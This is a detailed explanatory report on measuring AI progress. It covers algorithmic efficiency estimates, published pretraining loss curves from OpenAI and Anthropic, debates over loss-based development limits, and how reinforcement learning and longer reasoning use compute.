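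These totals are much less certain than the exponents. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the totals rely on extrapolating across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, a 25% smaller gap between the two exponents would lower the total to 485×, and a 25% larger gap would raise it to 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. It is more certain that a few changes account for most of the measured gain and that they help mainly at large scale.

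Mixtures of experts may belong with those changes. Gundlach's team assumed a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rose with compute. One estimated 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. This technique does little for a small model but has been used in several large ones.

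### How growth in compute can look like better algorithms

Progress is harder to divide into compute and algorithms when an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates the problem with the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Suppose transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 compute levels and 100 times as efficient at 2025 levels. A developer switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute it uses until 2025. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs still rises tenfold over those seven years, or 39% a year. A study of release dates and performance would record this as algorithmic progress, even though the developer's algorithm did not change after 2018.

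The rate of progress therefore depends on the model used as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to dense transformers, because the team assumes that mixtures of experts are always exactly twice as efficient as dense transformers.

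Measured efficiency gains are much smaller when compute is held fixed. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought reports a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 when compute grows as it did historically, which means efficiency doubles about every 7 months. For models that always use 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Most of this smaller gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

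One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a fixed limit would soon become too weak unless governments also restricted research. But if many algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs, the limit itself would slow algorithmic progress and stay effective for longer than the proposal assumes.

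It also matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster while the chip supply stays nearly constant. Forecasters often judge whether this could happen by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If growing compute inflated the efficiency growth rate, they will expect too much from research alone.

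Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees with this objection but thinks the error is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he uses invented numbers to compare two ways of measuring a year's progress. In his example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

- The company can ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the new model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3×.
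- It can instead train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then ask how much the 2025 algorithms would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5×.

Only the second calculation holds compute fixed. The first overstates the gain by a third in this example, far less than the distortion in a comparison with LSTMs. The distortion is smaller because last year's algorithms already include every older invention. When both sides use transformers, a transformer's growing advantage over an LSTM no longer counts as progress. Only inventions from the past year can benefit from the extra compute, and compute grows by a limited amount in that time.

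Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would make the error even smaller. His guess is plausible because they need to know which changes to keep. He asks the companies to publish both calculations, which would settle the question. His argument doesn't apply to studies that compare models released many years apart.

### Statistical estimates

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress come from records of existing models, because frontier experiments cost too much. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of almost 3× a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* says that dozens of statistical models gave a wide range of values and that the study covers only pretraining. The International AI Safety Report (2026)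 gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study.

The 2024 method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, but in practice some are well ahead of others. The method overstates progress if the developers with the best algorithms use less compute, and understates it if they use more. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than the study's estimate.

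A newer study tried to avoid this problem by first measuring how much compute helps when a developer changes nothing else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

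The same figures suggest a rough division of progress. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, with better algorithms and data supplying about 0.30, a little more than half, and compute the rest. But this division depends heavily on k, because the less extra compute helps, the more of the improvement algorithms and data must explain. They supply 47% of the progress with the value of k from Llama 2, and 73% with the value from Llama 3.1. The annual gain rises from 4× to 20×. Each value of k comes from only four models. The formula also gives b the same effect at every scale, so it counts scale-dependent gains as if they didn't depend on compute.

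### Catch-up progress

Estimates are higher when researchers measure how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. This catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because the original model and the one that matches it both exist. It is also faster, because later developers know the goal is possible and can train on the original model's outputs.

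In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, using an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line over time to the compute of models that reached it with less than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction was 16× a year, and a weighted average across levels was almost 60×.

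The results for single levels range from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year, which shows how fragile the method is. The highest value comes from six models released within seven months. One critic objected that the estimate started from models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others. Newer models may score higher partly because they were trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

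The table compares these results as yearly gains in compute efficiency.

| Source | What it measures | Gain a year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | model design, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated | 2.1× | depends on the exponents |
| Patel and Han | data and model recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9× | – |
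| Ho and colleagues (2025) | models at the capability frontier | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | models with the best algorithms and data | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Scher | catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for his forecast |
| Epoch AI | all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The two lowest figures come from experiments with pretraining alone. The higher ones come from released models, whose scores also reflect post-training and, in some cases, distillation. Distillation can make a model look extremely efficient because the model's compute figure usually leaves out the compute used to train its larger teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

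Epoch AI's figure is the best guess of its analyst Anson Ho, who also explains why it is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of it, though he isn't sure their effects are big enough.

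At the scale of GPT-2, software progress seems to have been much slower than the estimates for frontier models. Andrej Karpathy's recent nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a split of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips. The total cost is known, but the split is the author's guess. Excluding the hardware gain leaves 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment.

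### Hooker's argument about small models

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further, concluding from progress in efficiency that making models larger is no longer a reliable way to improve them. Hooker (2024) had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

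Hooker's examples are good evidence against judging a model by its size, and they weaken the case for laws that rely on a fixed compute threshold. The densing law describes the same trend. But a small new model that beats a large old one shows that methods have improved. Showing that scale has stopped helping would require comparing a small and a large model built with the same methods.

By the 6ND rule, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters. So some of the progress that Hooker attributes to better methods came from training small models with more compute.

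Small models can also depend on large ones. Karpathy argued in 2024 that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because ordinary web text mixes demonstrations of reasoning with facts that a model doesn't need to memorise. A large model can rewrite that text into better training material for a small one. If so, a laboratory that stopped building large models would eventually have no better training material for its small ones.

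Within each Llama generation, more compute produced more capable models. With the average value of k, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to the capability score, or roughly 70% of a year's progress at the frontier. The fall in k from 0.20 for Llama 2 to 0.12 for Llama 3.1 hints that this benefit is shrinking, which would strengthen Hooker's claim. But Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the lower value, and four models per generation are too few to establish a decline.

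## The laboratories' own measurements of pretraining

If extra compute is helping less than it used to, pretraining loss should show it, because it is measured before reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour. Laboratories track the loss of every large model they train, but they kept the figures secret until OpenAI published its own in November 2026. Before that, people who argued that pretraining had stalled had to rely on interviews, leaks and the models that companies chose to release.

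### The claim that pretraining had stalled

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His opinion carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and was among the best-known advocates of building larger models. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* points out that he also had a commercial interest, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its competitors. Three other sources told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at laboratories trying to beat GPT-4.

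Shortly before, The Information had reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected a significant improvement. Orion beat earlier models, but employees said the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might be no better at coding. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites similar reports from Bloomberg about Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a lukewarm reception. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws around pretraining, a method that might be "hitting a wall".

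SemiAnalysis offered a different explanation at the time. It reported that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved as much as its size predicted. It said Anthropic kept the model private and used it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15, so a company that could transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one had little reason to sell the large one.

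Both explanations fit the models that companies released in 2024, but they differ on loss. If pretraining had stalled, a much larger run would barely have lowered the loss. On SemiAnalysis's account, the loss of the largest models would have kept falling, but the public would not have seen it.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. The test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Each loss is a log-perplexity, so lower is better.

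GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 48%.

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, at 0.876, and OpenAI's models did not reach a similar level again until about GPT-5.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going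 from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

The claim of a stall was therefore partly right. For most of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining but before any post-training) hardly got better at predicting code. But GPT-4.5 shows that a larger training run still lowered the loss. Pretraining also progressed by matching an old loss with a much cheaper model, which a chart of loss against time doesn't show. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 was no worse than GPT-4's, although its speed and price suggested a much smaller model.

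Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining kept improving throughout and was just less exciting than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures support this claim for 2026, but they support it for the previous two years only if efficiency gains count as improvement. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would settle the question for those earlier years.

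Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing the research. But he says AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Loss levels and new abilities

Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to appear as loss falls. OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99 and reason productively in writing at 0.91. He reports transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects further abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

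These thresholds were identified after the fact, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz objects that other things were improving at the same time, so the jump in mathematics may be due as much to later training as to the better base model. The thresholds also come from one company's models on one test.

Microsoft soon supplied the first point in a second series. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable.

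### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's Kaplan published his company's losses in return. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. Anthropic also disclosed the losses of three unreleased models from August (0.238), September (0.231) and November (0.225).

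Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's. The two companies' models are similarly capable, so the gap almost certainly comes from different test data or units, and only the trend within each company is meaningful. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was smaller. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model, 2.4 times as fast. Even this overstates the speedup, because the 2026 period ends with an unreleased model. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, both released by November, the loss fell by only 0.013.

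Kaplan was mainly arguing against Pachocki's proposal to use loss alone to limit AI development. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which measures finished models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
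| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Claude, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. Developers can evidently improve a model a lot without improving its pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also notes.

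The same figures contain evidence in favour of pretraining, though Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on that evidence. The fairest comparison for GPT-4.5 is GPT-4o, because neither had the reinforcement learning used to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Other differences in post-training may explain some of the difference in scores. The people who were disappointed by GPT-4.5 were often comparing it with reasoning models instead.

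OpenAI's score rose by 49.4 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. The first 22 points came with o3, at nearly the same loss, so roughly 45% of the rise did not require a better base model. Anthropic's score also rose by 49.4 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, but only 10.5 points, or 21%, came while the loss stayed at 0.279. The rest of each rise came while loss was falling and post-training was changing, and the published pairs can't separate the two effects. To separate them, a laboratory would have to apply exactly the same post-training to two base models with different losses.

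The scores favour Claude because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic also extended Epoch's method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results connect these benchmarks to the public data. An AECI score is therefore not directly comparable with a score on Epoch's public index. These problems matter less for comparisons between models from the same company, such as GPT-4o and o1.

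### How often capability and loss move together

The timing of progress supports the same conclusion as Kaplan's pairs. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Its pretraining loss was flat at the time. In 2026, loss suddenly fell several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, as 机器之心 reports.

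The cause is harder to identify for Anthropic, whose scores began improving faster in late 2025, somewhere between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a loss of 0.279) and Mythos Preview (0.250). Better pretraining could explain this, but nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI a year earlier.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the relationship on models that anyone can run. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

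capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, is 6.9 points on Epoch's public index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress would have continued at about 52% of its pace (interval 35% to 75%) without any fall in loss.

The other half was associated with lower loss, so pretraining was a large part of recent progress in open models, though not most of it. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but the sample is only 19 models, and lower loss may partly reflect other things that good developers do. Ivanov also had to leave out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was too large for his machine. He isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. OpenAI's 45% is close to his estimate, but it comes from a cruder calculation on a different index.

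### Tokenizers

Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI didn't adjust its losses for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means that the same file contains fewer tokens. The model still has just as much to predict in total, but its total error is divided among fewer tokens, so the average loss per token goes up.

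If each new token held 3% more text, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.937 under the new tokenizer, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected switch would therefore make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026, because OpenAI would have had to return to shorter tokens.

Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text:

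bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

If OpenAI's tokens averaged four bytes, for example, MAI-2's loss of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. Companies would still have to agree on which text to test their models on. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case.

### A small and private test

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but sampling error could hardly explain the 2026 fall of 0.14. If the test had only 100,000 tokens and the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the sampling error of the average would be 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Tokens in the same file are related, which makes the true error larger, but OpenAI uses the same test for every model, so much of the error cancels when models are compared. A small test could easily produce the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3.

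A bigger problem is that the test is private, so outsiders can't check whether copies of the code, or text closely related to it, got into the training data of later models. MAI-2's result is somewhat reassuring, because a different company, Microsoft, trained it and its loss was still much lower than GPT-4.5's. But Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner, and this is a single result.

### Toby Ord's objection

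The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Ivanov cites Ord's post for the criticism that OpenAI tests its models on code, and that developers now train models on more code than before. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has improved at nothing else. Patel and Han avoided measuring loss in their experiment for the same reason.

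Pachocki concedes that, given what the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. He chose the code because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its own progress.

Ivanov's experiment provides a partial answer. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material newer than any model's training data. His main result was much the same for all three, and he concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much. But he was testing how loss relates to capability. He didn't test whether loss on code had fallen faster than loss on other text, which Ord's objection depends on. Open models may also have shifted towards code less abruptly than OpenAI's did.

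Anthropic's milder acceleration suggests that Ord may be right about the size of the change in OpenAI's curve but wrong about whether it happened. OpenAI could test this by measuring its thirteen models' loss on ordinary prose. If that loss also began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, more code in the training data would not explain the change.

### The unknown floor

Some of the loss on code is unavoidable, like the E in the Chinchilla formula, because programmers choose variable names and write comments that nobody could guess exactly. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know how large this unavoidable loss is. He expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach it, but each small reduction to represent a larger improvement in the model.

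The floor must be below 0.732, since a model has reached that value, but its exact value greatly affects the result. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as C^−0.18 when a developer increases compute (C) and divides it well between parameters and data. Applying that exponent to the fall from GPT-4 (0.91) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) gives the following.

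| Assumed floor | Fall in avoidable loss | Extra compute that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | about 12× |
| 0.6 | 48% | about 38× |
| 0.7 | 71% | nearly 1,000× |

The exponent comes from general text and would probably differ for code, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. The same published fall could reflect an ordinary increase in compute or a huge gain in efficiency.

The formula also allows a rough check of the reports about Orion. OpenAI's chief system architect spoke of aiming for a tenfold jump with GPT-4.5. If that meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.85 or lower for any floor below 0.732. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876. OpenAI's employees may therefore have been right that the model fell short of the gains expected from scaling, although an uncorrected change of tokenizer could account for some of the difference.

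### Compute, data or algorithms

A lower loss shows that pretraining improved, but not whether the improvement came from compute, data or algorithms. OpenAI's phrase "long term research and compute investments" covers all three. Some changes are mundane, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data, which Raschka mentions. Including more would lower the loss on a code test without extra compute.

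Kaplan is more definite about Anthropic, crediting algorithms with most of the growth in capability over the past few years. He considers a model's loss a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits his account. But he didn't publish the compute of any single model, and the largest Claude models, which have some of the lowest losses, may be the exceptions. Compute also affects loss indirectly, because researchers need it to run experiments to find better algorithms and to generate synthetic data.

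Loss figures could become less reliable if governments or companies adopt Pachocki's limits. Kaplan lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Developers had no such reason to inflate losses before anyone proposed a limit, so the existing curves may be more useful as historical evidence than later ones. If the curves also included each model's training compute and number of tokens, readers could compare the 2026 fall with what a scaling law predicts.

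## Reinforcement learning, inference and AI-assisted research

OpenAI's capability scores rose quickly in late 2024 and 2025 while its pretraining loss barely moved, so something other than better pretraining was improving its models. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the main candidates for that period. AI-assisted research is another candidate for 2026, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors.

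### The faster trend since September 2024

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set records on its Capabilities Index (ECI). The line for reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises 6 points a year. The reasoning line also started higher. When o1-mini came out, it stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a difference equal to roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

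The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two lines therefore cover mostly different periods, and the difference in slope includes the effects of everything else that changed between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes some of those changes, noting that developers used more reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the time their models began to write out reasoning. That study found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but not in the one based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

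The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis required the two lines to meet and found that the best meeting point was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That date doesn't rule out reasoning as the cause, because the method couldn't represent a sudden jump. The two newer lines, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, so the earlier method would have given a similar date even if the change was a jump in September.

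Models that share a base give cleaner evidence. DeepSeek made R1 by applying more post-training to DeepSeek-V3, and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3, a gain equal to about a year's progress at the older rate. Epoch estimates that the extra training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 18% of the compute used to train V3.

### How reinforcement learning uses compute

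In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem many times and a program checks the answers. The training software then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the base model solves sometimes but not always.

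With more compute, reinforcement learning can use more problems, more attempts and longer attempts. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar result for OpenAI's o1, whose accuracy on AIME rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

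Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied the relationship more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. They used the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours to predict the rest, and the prediction held. Training recipes differed in their ceilings, so one that looked better early on could end up worse. Many popular refinements changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling itself.

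A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable on any fixed set of problems and doesn't show that the model has stopped improving on harder ones. The study's largest run was also small by industry standards. By comparison, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind its best, for 2.1 million GPU-hours.

### How longer reasoning uses compute

A finished model can also do better if it spends more compute on each answer. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again, or it can make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

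1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. It solved 56% of them at least once, compared with 15.9% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts work well for software because tests can identify a successful one. Without a way to check the answers, the model may produce a correct one but fail to choose it.

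Inference compute can sometimes replace a larger model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that a small model with extra inference compute could beat one 14 times its size at equal total compute. This was true only for problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was a better use of compute.

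Epoch's scores show roughly how much extra inference compute improves a recent model. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that use more compute on each answer. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, and the gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each of these gaps is within the margin of error. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the current rate, so the extra compute helps but doesn't replace a new generation of models.

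### Ord's argument that the cheap gains are ending

Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. On OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy rose about half as fast with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute as with each tenfold increase in inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times as much inference would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Each new GPT generation has usually used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord used earlier estimates that this improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference, so matching it with reinforcement learning would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much compute.

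Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little information each attempt provides. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer for every token, which provides about 1.3 bits at GPT-4's loss of 0.91. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 30,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the result provides 0.8 bits, which is nearly 50,000 times less information per token than in pretraining. The bits aren't equally useful, though, because much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns the wording of web pages, while the result of an attempt concerns exactly the ability the developer wants.

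Developers could tolerate this inefficiency because they started with almost no compute going to reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as pretraining. For Grok 4, it uses a range of 10% to 100%, with the upper end taken from a slide that xAI showed at the launch. For Grok 3, it assumes a tenth as much, or 1% to 10%. The table shows total compute as reinforcement learning grows tenfold with each row and pretraining stays fixed at 1.

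| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute costs almost nothing, while the last makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the industry was close to the point where further growth would make training much more expensive. Longer reasoning is also expensive, because the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model.

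*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar forecast, a guess that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, though it takes a more favourable view of the method. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Horizons had historically grown 3- to 4-fold a year, in step with compute. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they were about ten times longer than the old trend predicted. Developers had thus gained about two years of ordinary progress without raising their compute costs any faster than before.

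### What happened in 2026

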